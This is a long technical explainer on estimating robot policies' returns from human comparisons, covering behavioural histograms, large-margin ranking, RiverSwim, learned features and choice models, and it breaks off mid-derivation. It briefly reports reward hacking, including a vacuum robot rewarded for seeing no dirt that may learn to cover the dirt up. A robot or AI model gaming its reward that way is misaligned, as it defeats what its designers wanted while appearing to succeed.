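# Estimating the return of robot policies from human comparisons

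## What a policy's return is and why people are asked to compare

A robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions from what it senses. The policy's return is the total reward the robot can expect to collect by following that rule. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a robot by trial and error, a programmer writes the reward as a formula, so the return can be estimated by running the robot and adding up the rewards it collects. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula that captures what they want, but a person can watch two attempts and tell which went better. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses these comparisons. One of its main tools is the return estimate, a function fitted to the comparisons that gives each policy a number and is meant to rank policies in the same order as their true returns.

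### From reward to return

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) includes a test case in which a small simulated robot must reach a green zone at the far end of a maze. The robot has eight infra-red sensors with a range of six centimetres. Its policy is a small neural network that turns the sensor readings into two motor commands, one for speed and one for turning. The network has 121 adjustable numbers, and each setting of those numbers is a different policy.

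A run is one execution of a policy from start to finish. Each run here lasts 2,000 time steps, and a well-driven robot needs about 1,000 of them to reach the zone. The sequence of states and actions in a run is its trajectory.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every time step it spends in the green zone and 0 everywhere else. In a 2,000-step run, it collects 1,000 if it arrives at step 1,000 and stays there, or 800 if it arrives at step 1,200. Many formulas also discount rewards by multiplying the reward at step h by γ^h, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.999, the two runs total about 232 and 166, so discounting increases the earlier run's relative advantage. Discounting also keeps the total finite when a run has no fixed end.

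The same policy does not produce the same run every time, because sensors are noisy and starting positions vary. The return of a policy π is therefore an average over its runs:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h} \gamma^h r_h\right]$$

Here r_h is the reward at step h and E is the average. Without discounting, a policy that arrives at step 1,000 in half its runs and never arrives in the rest has a return of 500. A slower policy that arrives at step 1,400 every time has a return of 600, so it is better by this measure, even though its best run is worse than the first policy's.

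### Why the reward may be missing

The reward in this example is easy to write but hard to learn from. A robot with a random policy almost never reaches the zone, so nearly every early run earns zero reward and provides no information for improving the policy. The designer could add points for getting closer, but in a maze, heading straight for the goal may lead to a dead end. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (Kraus and Kuckling, 2026) describes the same problem in swarm robotics. Rewarding only the outcome may give too little information early on, while also rewarding how the robot gets there invites reward hacking, in which the robot scores highly by doing something nobody wanted.

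Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, so it may learn to cover the dirt up. They also note that some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a treatment problem, seem to call for an infinitely negative reward, which standard algorithms cannot handle. They add that when several aims compete, the designer has to assign a number to a trade-off that nobody has stated.

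Akrour and colleagues turned to comparisons because of swarm robotics, in which many simple robots each act on local information. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) point out in *APRIL* that nobody knows what reward an individual robot should get when the target behaviour exists only at the level of the swarm. Simulators help less than they do elsewhere, because the computation they need grows faster than the number of robots, and small manufacturing differences between cheap robots make physical results vary. Demonstrating the behaviour is also difficult, since a person can hardly take the place of one robot in a swarm and often does not know what the finished behaviour looks like.

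Demonstrating a behaviour to a swarm has become a little easier since then. Kraus and Kuckling built a tool that lets an operator steer a simulated swarm with commands such as "stop", "come" and "leave", and they trained policies for three real robots on the recordings. They kept to six basic missions, such as gathering and spreading out, to reduce the risk that the operator would fail. Most other work on imitation in swarms takes its examples from a policy that already performs the task. Kraus and Kuckling call this a bootstrapping paradox, because anyone who has that policy does not need to imitate it. Comparisons rely instead on people's ability to recognise different collective behaviours when they see them. People do this fairly easily, according to *How Swarms Differ* (2026), whereas automatic methods need numerical features.

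Language models can now write reward functions, but this does not solve the whole problem. In Eureka, a 2023 system, a model proposes 16 reward programs per round, a simulator trains a policy on each, and training statistics guide the next round. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments. But *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) explains that Eureka selects the best rewards using a ground-truth measure of task success, so somebody has already defined success. Rewards found in simulation can also fail on real robots. With a policy trained on one reward that Eureka found without any precautions for transfer, a real four-legged robot had a forward speed of 0.0 metres per second.

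When no measure of success exists, the model has only a description to work from. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tried working from descriptions for pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. An extremely detailed description of the true reward often didn't produce a better match than no description.

### What a person can supply instead

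A person who cannot write the reward may still be able to perform the task. The robot can then copy the performance, or an algorithm can look for a reward that would explain it (inverse reinforcement learning). Either way, the person has to be good at the task, usually while controlling the robot's body. A judge, the person who compares runs or policies, only has to know whether one behaviour comes closer to the goal than another. The runs a judge watches are also feasible, since the robot produced them. Akrour and colleagues call a run shown to a judge a demonstration, but most other authors use that word for the human's performance. Wirth and colleagues add that inverse reinforcement learning cannot improve on the expert's examples, because it gets no feedback on anything else.

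Comparing is also clearly less physical work than guiding a robot arm by hand, but there is little evidence that it is less mental work. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had 12 people answer comparison questions about a robot arm carrying a mug, and set their workload ratings against those of 12 others who had physically guided an arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparing and 31.7 for guiding. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparing and 24.2 for guiding, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. An earlier study, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), found that people who struggled to steer a robot remotely still did not rate a system that added comparisons as easier to use. Several complained about the roughly 45 seconds it took to generate each question.

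Another option is to score each run on its own. Scores contain more information than comparisons, because they determine a ranking but can't be recovered from it. Wirth and colleagues find it unclear whether people can convey this extra information reliably. A judge who gives a stuck maze robot 6 out of 10 may give the same run an 8 after watching ten worse ones. Reward sketching, which Wan and colleagues describe, collects even more detail. An annotator draws a curve between 0 and 1 along a video's timeline to record how far the task has progressed at each frame.

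A comparison is one judgement that one option is better than another, or that the two are tied. The options can be whole runs, but a judge could also compare two actions in the same situation, which requires foreseeing where each action leads. Two whole runs already show their outcomes, so Wirth and colleagues consider them the least demanding thing to compare. They make the algorithm's task harder, however, because it has to work out which part of a run led to the preference. This is especially difficult when the runs start from different points, since the better run may just have had the easier start. As of 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle different starting points.

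Somebody also has to produce the runs, including bad ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that collecting many poor runs is too dangerous in some settings, and Merker and colleagues showed their participants simulated motions for much the same reason. A single comparison also provides very little information. Akrour and colleagues limited themselves to between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings from the judge, and designed much of their method around that limit.

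### The four-step loop

Their method repeats four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy while the judge watches.
2. The judge ranks it against policies the robot has shown before.
3. An algorithm fits a return estimate to all the rankings so far, treating each one as a constraint on the estimate.
4. The robot generates new policies, tries them out without the judge, and selects one that scores well on the estimate and also differs from the policies already shown. That policy becomes the next demonstration.

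The loop starts with two policies chosen to behave as differently as possible. In the 2012 version, the judge compares each new demonstration only with the best one so far, which is less work than placing it in a full ranking.

In the maze, the judge prefers the run that reaches the green zone earlier or, if neither reaches it, the run that gets closer. Two runs that differ by less than 50 time steps or 50 units of distance count as a tie. The estimate in step 3 uses only the robot's log of sensor and motor values, not those distances, because a real robot in an unmapped place would have nothing else. In these experiments a program applied the judge's rule, so the results are evidence about the fitting and the search but provide little evidence about how real people judge.

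### Reward, utility and return

Papers in this area use "reward" to mean three different quantities, and a method that estimates one of them well may estimate another badly.

The reward r(s) of a state s is 1 in the green zone and 0 outside. The utility U(τ) of a whole run τ is the unobserved value that the judge is supposed to see in it. The return J(π) of a policy π is the average utility of the runs it produces. Many methods assume that utility is the sum of state rewards. Merker and colleagues, for instance, give each state a weighted sum of features, such as the distance between the mug and a laptop, and add these up along the run.

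The assumption can fail even in the maze. To measure their results, Akrour and colleagues gave each run a "true" return, which was the time left when the robot first reached the zone or, if it never did, minus its closest distance to the zone. A run that arrives at step 1,200 scores 800, and one that gets no nearer than 300 units scores −300. Two failed runs with the same closest distance score the same, even if one robot stays at that distance for an instant and the other for a thousand steps. No fixed reward per state can reproduce this rule unless the state includes the closest distance so far. A human judge may well follow a similar rule and give credit for nearly reaching the zone, in which case an algorithm that looks only for state rewards will fit the wrong kind of function.

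Current systems show the same gap between targets. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 automatic evaluators on videos of real robots. The best ranked whole runs well enough to select or filter them, but their moment-to-moment scores tracked how much of the run had elapsed more closely than the state of the task.

### What a comparison leaves open

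A judge who prefers run A to run B reveals that U(A) is greater than U(B), and nothing about the size of the gap. Add 1,000 to every utility, or double them all, and every comparison comes out as before. The zero point and the unit of a return estimate are therefore conventions. A policy with an estimate of 4 is not twice as good as one with an estimate of 2, and a negative estimate does not mean that the policy is bad. (The zero of a reward per time step is a different matter. If runs differ in length, a constant added at every step favours the longer ones.)

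Comparisons of single runs leave even the spacing between utilities undetermined, and this can affect which policy is best. In the earlier example, one policy collects 1,000 or nothing with equal chance, and a slower one always collects 600. Squaring every utility keeps the runs in the same order but changes the averages from 500 against 600 to 500,000 against 360,000, so the risky policy now comes out ahead. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that error-free comparisons of runs yield only an order, which is not enough to identify the best policy when chance affects the outcome. A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more. If mistakes become rarer as the gap between two runs widens, following a known formula such as the Bradley–Terry model, then the size of the gap can be calculated from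 how often the judge makes mistakes.

### Two uses of the estimate

In the four-step loop, the estimate is used to find a better policy. It replaces the human judge when the robot evaluates candidates that no person will see. Akrour and colleagues state in the 2012 paper that an accurate estimate is only a means to a competent policy, so errors about hopeless policies matter little. Overestimates are dangerous, because a search for the highest estimate tends to find the policies that are overrated. The same holds for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where people compare short clips and a reward fitted to their answers is used to train the agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that because the reward function is fitted to predict comparisons but then used to train a policy, the policy may be worse than it could have been.

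The estimate can also rank policies that already exist, as in RoboArena, where people compare fixed robot policies without knowing which is which. Only the order matters here, and no policy is being optimized against the estimate. But a ranking also has to place mediocre policies correctly, and comparisons between the best two don't help order the rest.

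## Fitting a return estimate to a ranked list of demonstrations

A ranking covers only the policies that the judge has watched. Estimating the return of any other policy requires a numerical description of it, and policies with similar descriptions should have similar returns. Preference-based Policy Learning, the 2011 method behind the four-step loop, derives this description from the robot's log of sensor and motor values, then fits a weighted sum of the description's numbers to the ranking.

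### Why a network's weights make a poor description

Akrour and colleagues argue that the distance between two policies' neural network weights is a poor guide to how differently the policies behave. The maze robot's 121 weights would otherwise be the obvious description of its policy, because the robot already has them and the search for new policies works by changing them.

A small change in a policy network's weights can cause a large change in behaviour. In their 2012 paper, Akrour and colleagues give the example of a robot in front of an obstacle. A slight adjustment to the weights can make it turn right instead of left, and it may then spend the rest of the run in another part of the maze. A score that is a weighted sum of the network's weights must be almost the same for both policies.

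Very different weights can also produce identical behaviour. The maze network has ten neurons in its hidden layer, between the inputs and the outputs. Renumbering those neurons and moving their connections with them reorders the list of weights but leaves every motor command the same. Ten neurons can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways, so nearly every policy has millions of copies in weight space. A weighted sum will usually give the copies different scores, and a few dozen rankings are far too few to correct this.

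Later work confirms how redundant the weights are. In *From Parameters to Behaviors*, Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to compress policies according to how they act. They shrank each policy's description by up to five orders of magnitude and kept most of the range of behaviour.

One way to avoid the redundancy is to describe a policy by the actions it takes in a fixed set of probing states. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) introduced this method as "network fingerprinting". Renumbered copies then have the same fingerprint, an advantage that *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) also points out.

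Two policies with nearly the same actions can reach very different states, because small differences accumulate over a run. In *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026) cite an upper bound on how much the states that two policies visit can differ, which is the largest difference between their actions in any one state multiplied by the number of steps. Over a 2,000-step run, the bound therefore allows a large difference in the states visited even when the actions barely differ at each step. They report that compression by actions collapsed on harder tasks such as Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and they switched to comparing the states that policies visit.

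### From a log to a histogram

Akrour and colleagues had already used a similar approach in 2011. Their behavioural representation describes a policy by the situations in which the robot spends its time, where a situation is a combination of sensor readings and motor commands.

At each time step, the maze robot's log gains a row of ten numbers: eight sensor readings and two motor commands. An algorithm sorts these rows into clusters as they arrive:

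1. It measures the distance from the new row to the centre of every existing cluster. The distance is the largest difference in any one of the ten numbers.
2. If every centre is more than ε away, the row becomes the centre of a new cluster.
3. At the end of the run, it calculates the fraction of time steps whose rows lie within ε of each centre.

In symbols, if x_h is the row at step h, s_i is the centre of cluster i and H is the number of steps, the i-th entry in the description of policy π is

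$$\mu_\pi[i] = \frac{\left|\{h : \lVert x_h - s_i\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon\}\right|}{H}$$

The designer chooses ε. Akrour and colleagues set it to 0.45, which gave fewer than 1,000 clusters.

A simpler robot has one front sensor, which reads 0 in open space and 1 when touching a wall, and one speed command between 0 and 1. ε is still 0.45, and each run lasts ten steps. In run A, the robot starts in the open at high speed. Its first row, (0.0, 0.9), becomes the centre of cluster 1. The next two rows, (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.8), are close enough to belong to it. At step 4 the robot approaches a wall and the row is (0.6, 0.7). The sensor value is 0.6 from the centre of cluster 1, so this row starts cluster 2. At step 5 the robot is against the wall and has slowed down, and the row is (0.9, 0.2). Its speed is 0.5 from that of cluster 2, so this row starts cluster 3, where the robot stays for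 the rest of the run.

In run B, a different policy spends seven steps in cluster 1 and two in cluster 2. It also spends one step moving slowly in the open, at (0.1, 0.1), and this starts cluster 4. The two histograms are:

| Cluster | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1: open space, fast | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2: near a wall, fast | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3: against a wall, slow | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4: open space, slow | 0 | 0.1 |

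Cluster 4 did not exist when run A took place, so run A gets a 0 there. This keeps old and new histograms comparable while the robot goes on discovering new situations. (Clusters can overlap, and the 2011 formula counts a row in every cluster that it fits, so the fractions can add up to more than 1. In the 2012 version they add up to exactly 1.)

The histogram requires no expert knowledge of the task, and it groups together many policies whose differences have no practical effect. One of the 2011 tests uses a four-by-four grid, where a policy assigns one of four moves to each cell. There are 4^16 such policies, about 4.3 billion, but over a 16-step run they produce only 6,334 different histograms.

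The histogram discards some information that could matter to a judge. It doesn't record the order of events, so a robot that frees itself from a wall and then drives off can have the same histogram as one that drives around and then gets stuck. It also doesn't record location. The infra-red sensors have a range of six centimetres, so all places in the maze far from the walls produce similar readings, and the sensors can't detect that a floor is green. The estimate therefore can't depend directly on whether the robot reaches the green zone, only on ways of sensing and moving that tend to go with reaching it.

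### The large-margin problem

The return estimate multiplies each entry of the histogram by a cluster weight and adds up the results:

$$J(\mu) = w \cdot \mu = \sum_i w[i]\,\mu[i]$$

When the fractions add up to 1, this is the same as giving the robot a reward of w[i] for every time step in cluster i and averaging over the run. So the method assumes that utility is a sum of state rewards, treating each cluster as a state. The rule for judging maze runs doesn't satisfy this assumption, so the estimate can only approximate that rule.

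To find the weights, the algorithm solves a standard problem from machine learning, the ranking version of the support vector machine:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i,j}\xi_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_i - w\cdot\mu_j \ \ge\ 1-\xi_{ij},\qquad \xi_{ij}\ge 0,$$

with one pair of constraints for every pair of demonstrations in which the judge prefers i to j.

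Without ξ, the main constraint would require the preferred demonstration to score at least 1 more than the other. The 1 is arbitrary and sets the unit of the estimate. If the required gap were 0, the algorithm could satisfy all the constraints by setting every weight to zero, without learning anything.

The term ½||w||² is half the sum of the squared weights. Many weight vectors may satisfy the constraints, and minimizing this term selects the shortest. When rescaled to length 1, this vector gives the widest possible gap between the two demonstrations that are hardest to separate. This gap is the margin that gives the method its name. Because the weights are squared, the term is also smaller when a given total weight is spread over several clusters than when it is all on one.

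The slack variable ξ_ij measures how far a pair falls short of the required gap. If it is between 0 and 1, the order is right but the gap is too small. If it is above 1, the estimate puts the pair in the wrong order. C is the penalty per unit of shortfall. Raising C reduces the shortfall, so that more comparisons can be satisfied, but allows larger weights. Akrour and colleagues used C = 1 in 2011 and C = 100 in 2012.

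Suppose the judge prefers run B to run A in the example above. The difference between the histograms, B minus A, is (0.4, 0.1, −0.6, 0.1), and the squares of its entries add up to 0.54. The shortest w that gives a gap of exactly 1 is this difference divided by 0.54, or about (0.74, 0.19, −1.11, 0.19), for which ½||w||² is 0.93. With C = 1, however, setting w equal to the difference itself gives a lower objective. The gap is then 0.54 and the shortfall 0.46, so the objective is 0.27 + 0.46 = 0.73. Run A scores −0.23 and run B scores 0.31, so the order is right although the gap is smaller than the constraint required. The solution reaches the full gap only if C is at least 1.85.

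These weights can score policies that nobody has judged. A policy that drives fast through open space for the entire run gets 0.4, which is more than run B. That score may be undeserved, because the judge may have liked run B for turning away from the wall, which the new policy never has to do. One comparison isn't enough to determine which behavior the judge liked, so the algorithm gives each cluster credit in proportion to how much the two runs differ in it.

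With more demonstrations, the solution is still a sum of differences between histograms, each multiplied by a number between 0 and C, so any cluster that no demonstration has visited keeps a weight of zero. A full ranking of 39 demonstrations contains 741 pairs, but their differences span at most 38 independent directions. With several hundred clusters, the judge's answers constrain only a small part of w, and the preference for small weights determines the rest.

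### RiverSwim and the meaning of the numbers

RiverSwim is an artificial problem simple enough to solve by hand. Its states form a row, numbered from left to right. The robot starts at state 1, can move left or right, and should reach the right end. A policy specifies a direction for every state, but only the first state where it moves left matters, because the robot never gets beyond it. Akrour and colleagues simplify the histogram here to a 1 for every state the robot reaches and a 0 for the others. The judge prefers whichever policy gets further.

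Suppose there are six states and three demonstrations, which reach states 2, 5 and 6. Their descriptions are (1,1,0,0,0,0), (1,1,1,1,1,0) and (1,1,1,1,1,1). Subtracting neighbours in the ranking gives two constraints:

$$w_3 + w_4 + w_5 \ge 1, \qquad w_6 \ge 1$$

Any weights that satisfy these two constraints also satisfy the comparison between the best and the worst demonstration. All three robots reach states 1 and 2, so the algorithm sets the weights there to 0, since other values would make w longer without helping to separate the demonstrations. The weights of states 3 to 5 must add up to 1. The algorithm gives each state 1/3 because an equal split minimizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 1/3 here but would be 1 if one state had all the weight. State 6 gets a weight of 1. If C is at least 1, no slack is needed.

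The estimates for the three demonstrations are therefore 0, 1 and 2. If the true return is the number of the furthest state, the true gaps are 3 and 1, but the estimated gaps are both 1. Returns of 2, 5 and 1,000 would lead to the same estimates, because the judge would give the same answers.

The estimated gaps do depend on what else the robot has demonstrated. Add a fourth policy that reaches state 4. States 3 and 4 now get a weight of 1/2 each and states 5 and 6 get 1 each, so the policies that reach states 2, 4, 5 and 6 score 0, 1, 2 and 3. The gap between the policies that reach states 2 and 5 has doubled, although neither policy has changed and the judge has not changed their order. In RiverSwim, the estimate of a demonstrated policy is simply the number of demonstrated policies that it beats. (Akrour and colleagues state that the weights add up to the number of demonstrations. The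 correct total is one less.)

The spacing therefore comes from the 1 in the constraints and the choice of demonstrations, not from the judge. As with the risky maze policy, this can mislead when a policy's outcomes are random. With the original three demonstrations, a policy that reaches state 6 half the time and state 2 otherwise gets only to state 4 on average, but its average estimate is 1, the same as for a policy that always reaches state 5.

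Scores for undemonstrated policies need similar caution. A policy that reaches state 3 scores 1/3 and one that reaches state 4 scores 2/3, but both values come entirely from the equal split. If the river had a seventh state, a policy that reached it would score 2, the same as one that stopped at state 6, because the new state has a weight of zero. Since the estimate alone does not reward going further than the robot has already been, the method adds a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour when it selects the next demonstration. Akrour and colleagues prove that, with this bonus, the robot keeps making progress in RiverSwim. In a river of N states, each random change to the current best policy has at least a 1/(eN) chance of producing one that gets exactly one state further, or about 1 in 16 for six states.

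### How well it worked in simulation

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems, using a program as the judge, and averaged each result over 41 repetitions. They compared the method with an "expert-only" version, which has no return estimate and submits every candidate policy to the judge, and with novelty search, which does not use the judge and looks for policies that behave differently from earlier ones.

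In the maze, the robot first reached the green zone after an average of 39 demonstrations, while the expert-only version needed 140. Akrour and colleagues attribute the difference to the return estimate, which filters out unpromising policies before the judge has to watch them. However, before each new demonstration the robot generates ten batches of seven policies and runs every policy to obtain its histogram, so 39 demonstrations involve more than 2,500 runs that the judge never sees. This makes sense if the judge's time is the scarce resource, but less so if every run wears out a real robot.

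The maze also provides the best evidence for the histogram. Akrour and colleagues fitted the same kind of estimate to the network's 121 weights instead and changed nothing else. The robot then learned very little from the estimate and needed as many demonstrations as the expert-only version. Describing the policy with the histogram must therefore account for most of the threefold reduction in demonstrations.

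In another test, two robots following the same policy had to explore an arena together. The program counted the floor tiles that either robot explored while the two were within 100 units of each other. The task is difficult because most policies make the robots wander apart, and their sensors can barely distinguish another robot from an obstacle. The method needed roughly a tenth as many demonstrations as the expert-only version. This reduction may be larger than in the maze because good behaviour is rarer, so filtering removes more, but that is a guess, since the two tests differ in many other ways.

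On the small grid, the robot has to reach the opposite corner and stay there. Novelty search found an optimal policy after about 20 demonstrations, while the preference-based method took about 30. With only 6,334 possible behaviours, trying something different each time is enough to find an optimal policy quickly. But novelty search doesn't stay near a good policy once it has found one. Over the first 100 demonstrations it found two optimal policies on average, while the preference-based method found about 25. In the larger problems, novelty search did worse than even the expert-only version, slightly with two robots and clearly in the maze.

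Starting the loop with two deliberately different policies instead of random ones made little difference after the first few steps. With two robots, it may even have made the results somewhat worse by the end.

All of these savings depend on a judge who applies one fixed rule without mistakes, and that rule also largely determines what counts as success. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag later tried a method derived from this one on a physical e-puck, a small wheeled research robot.

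### Where clusters and constraints run out

Akrour and colleagues say the main limitation is the growth in the number of clusters. This number rises roughly as (1/ε)^b, where b is the number of independent ways in which the log's rows vary. Halving ε multiplies the number of clusters by about 8 if b is 3, and by about 1,000 if all ten numbers in a row vary independently. A robot with a camera would have far more than ten numbers per row.

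Large clusters group dissimilar situations together. If sensor values run from 0 to 1, then with ε = 0.45 the algorithm puts readings almost half the range apart in the same cluster. Smaller clusters would separate more situations, but there would be less evidence about each cluster, because a comparison affects only the weights of clusters that at least one of its two runs visited. With very small clusters, a new policy would spend most of its time in clusters that no demonstration had reached, and its score would stay close to zero whatever it did. Akrour and colleagues suggested making clusters finer only where necessary, but left this for later work.

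The histogram also depends on where the robot starts, since a run that begins in a corner contains more wall readings than one that begins in the open. Akrour and colleagues suggest ignoring the first part of each run to reduce this effect. The environment must also contain something for the robot to sense, and they note that in an empty arena a robot can only visit a single cluster.

Another weakness of the fitting problem is that it doesn't model how judges make mistakes. A slack of 0.46 is a penalty, not a 46% chance that the judge was wrong. Slack doesn't reliably reveal mistakes either. In the 2012 paper, Akrour and colleagues assume that some set of weights satisfies every comparison, because there are always few comparisons relative to the number of clusters. By the same reasoning, the algorithm can usually fit a mistaken judgement as easily as a correct one. Conversely, if two runs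 have identical histograms, no weights can separate them, so even a sound preference between them always requires a slack of 1. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag replaced these constraints with a method that allows for a judge's errors and lapses of interest.

### Learned features in place of clusters

Researchers still describe policies by where they spend their time. Fraschini and colleagues use a policy's state occupancy, which is the average fraction of a run that it spends in each state:

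$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} P_\pi(s_h = s)$$

This is essentially the 2011 histogram, averaged over runs and with states instead of clusters. Fraschini and colleagues use it to compress policies, without a judge.

Successor features generalise the idea. Each state s gets a list of features φ(s), and a policy's description is the discounted sum of the features that it can expect to encounter. As *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) defines them,

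$$\psi(s,a,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \varphi(s_t)\ \Big|\ s,a\right]$$

with the reward assumed to be a weighted sum of the same features. If each feature is 1 inside one cluster and 0 elsewhere, ψ is the discounted time that the robot spends in each cluster. Akrour and colleagues mention in a footnote to the 2012 paper that they could have used exactly this in place of the time fraction.

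The features can come from a reward-free representation instead of clustering. An algorithm learns these features from recorded behaviour before anyone specifies a task. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, combine such features with human comparisons. They build on forward-backward representation learning, which trains two networks, F and B, to predict how much discounted time a robot will spend in any given state. The prediction is the product F(s,a,z)·B(s′), where s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the future state and z is a list of numbers that specifies the task.

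The network B supplies the features. It gives two states similar features if the robot tends to reach them from the same places, whereas clustering groups states that have similar readings. For example, two points on opposite sides of a thin wall have almost the same coordinates, so clustering by coordinates would merge them. But they may be a long drive apart, and B can learn to separate them.

Yang and colleagues describe a segment σ of k steps by its average features and score it with a weighted sum:

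$$B(\sigma) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} B(s_i), \qquad \text{score}(\sigma) = z\cdot B(\sigma)$$

If B(s) were a list with a 1 for the cluster that contains s and a 0 for every other cluster, B(σ) would be the 2011 histogram. As before, the estimate is an average of state features multiplied by weights that an algorithm fits to comparisons.

In the large-margin problem, a pair adds no penalty once the gap between the scores reaches 1. Yang and colleagues instead use a logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−gap)), which keeps falling as the gap grows. It is 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 0.31 at a gap of 1. This loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, so the gap corresponds to a probability that the judge prefers one segment to the other.

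They also tried a margin-based cost, which gave lower average scores than the logistic cost in all three groups of tasks where they compared the two. On the tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, for example, the margin cost averaged 754 out of 1,000 and the logistic cost averaged 847. However, their margin applied to distances between feature lists, so this did not directly test the 2011 problem.

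The new features are also much more compact. Yang and colleagues use 50 or 100 per state, and the number stays fixed when the robot encounters something new. But the features require a lot of data in advance. For each simulated robot, they trained the networks on 5 million recorded steps, which took about 20 hours. The 2011 robot started with no data and built its clusters on board as it went.

The methods also differ in how they find a policy after fitting. The 2011 estimate can only score a policy once the robot has run it, so finding a good one takes thousands of trials. In the forward-backward method, the list z that scores segments also specifies a policy, which chooses the action with the highest value of F(s,a,z)·z.

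Yang and colleagues tested their method on 16 simulated tasks, with a program judging 2,000 comparisons per task. They first kept the features fixed and fitted only z, which is the closest equivalent to the 2011 method. This version averaged 533 on tasks with a two-legged walker, against 254 for the best competing method that learns from comparisons. On tasks where a point has to reach a goal in a four-room maze, it averaged only 69, against 338 for the best competitor. When the algorithm also used the comparisons to adjust the features, the averages rose to 763 on the walker tasks and 571 on the maze tasks. So features learned without any task in mind sometimes needed this adjustment, but the 2011 method never adjusts its clusters in response to the ranking.

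Cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 reduced the adjusted version's performance on the four-legged robot by only about 10%.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many features as there are combinations of state and action. With fewer, the predicted values for some reward will be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. The small grid, with 16 cells and four moves, needs at least 64 features, and no finite number is enough for a robot with continuous sensors. A description with 50 or 100 features therefore works only if it can express what the judge wants.

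Yang and colleagues checked this by fitting weighted sums of the features to the true rewards of their tasks. The evidence is weaker than their description of the errors as extremely low suggests. The largest mean squared error, for a simulated cheetah's walking task, was 0.058, or a typical error of 0.24 on a reward that runs from 0 to 1. The smallest errors came from the four-room maze, where the reward is almost always zero, so a weighted sum can predict it closely without capturing the goal.

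Missing data causes the same problem as it did for the histogram. The recorded runs in the four-room maze rarely entered the bottom-right room, and even with adjusted features the method scored only 6 when the goal was there. The 2011 method gives an unvisited cluster a weight of zero. A learned network assigns features even to places it has hardly seen, but those features may be meaningless.

Results with human judges are harder to interpret. For a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, Yang and colleagues used two sets of 100 human comparisons from earlier research. They found that 60% of the answers in one set and 55% in the other contradicted the task's own reward, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. The method still scored 70 and 89 on the two versions of the task, against 76 and 75 for a competing method. But training for this task also included imitating the recorded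 runs, which probably contributed more than the comparisons did.

Other current systems learn their features from video. *Robometer* (2026) describes a reward model for robot arms that trains on both the task's progress at each frame of an expert's demonstration and comparisons of which of two trajectories is better. Progress labels apply only within a single trajectory, while the comparisons order trajectories relative to one another, as they did in 2011. The trajectories can now come from different tasks, robots and camera angles. Adding comparisons made the model better at separating successful attempts from poor ones, even when all the original training runs were expert demonstrations.

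## Choice models that turn return differences into preference probabilities

A choice model is a formula for the probability that a judge prefers one option to another, given the utilities of both. The large-margin method does not provide this probability. A choice model is also needed to infer the size of a utility gap from how often the judge prefers each option.

### Utility plus noise

Most choice models start from random utility. The judge perceives the utility of each option plus a random error and picks the option with the larger total. If u_i is the utility of option i and ε_i is the error, the judge prefers i to j when u_i + ε_i is larger than u_j + ε_j. Every comparison has fresh errors, so the same judge may answer the same question differently another time. Rearranging gives

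$$P(i \succ j) = P(\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i < u_i - u_j) = F(u_i - u_j),$$

where F(x) is the probability that the difference between the two errors is below x. Only the gap in utility matters. The examples here give each policy a single utility, as if all its runs were alike.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed in 1927 that the errors are Gaussian. If each has standard deviation σ and they are independent, their difference is Gaussian too, with variance 2σ². Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the difference gives the Thurstone model, also known as the probit model:

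$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The judge prefers the better option 84% of the time when the gap is σ√2, and 98% of the time when the gap is twice as large.

The Bradley–Terry model follows from errors with a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side. The perceived utility of option i then falls below x with probability exp(−γ_i e^(−x/β)), where β sets the spread of the errors and γ_i = e^(u_i/β) is the option's strength. To find the probability that the judge prefers i, take each value x that the perceived utility of i could have, multiply its density by the probability that j falls below x, and add up the results:

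$$P(i \succ j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\gamma_j e^{-x/\beta}}\; \frac{\gamma_i}{\beta}\, e^{-x/\beta}\, e^{-\gamma_i e^{-x/\beta}}\, dx$$

Substituting t = e^(−x/β) simplifies the integral:

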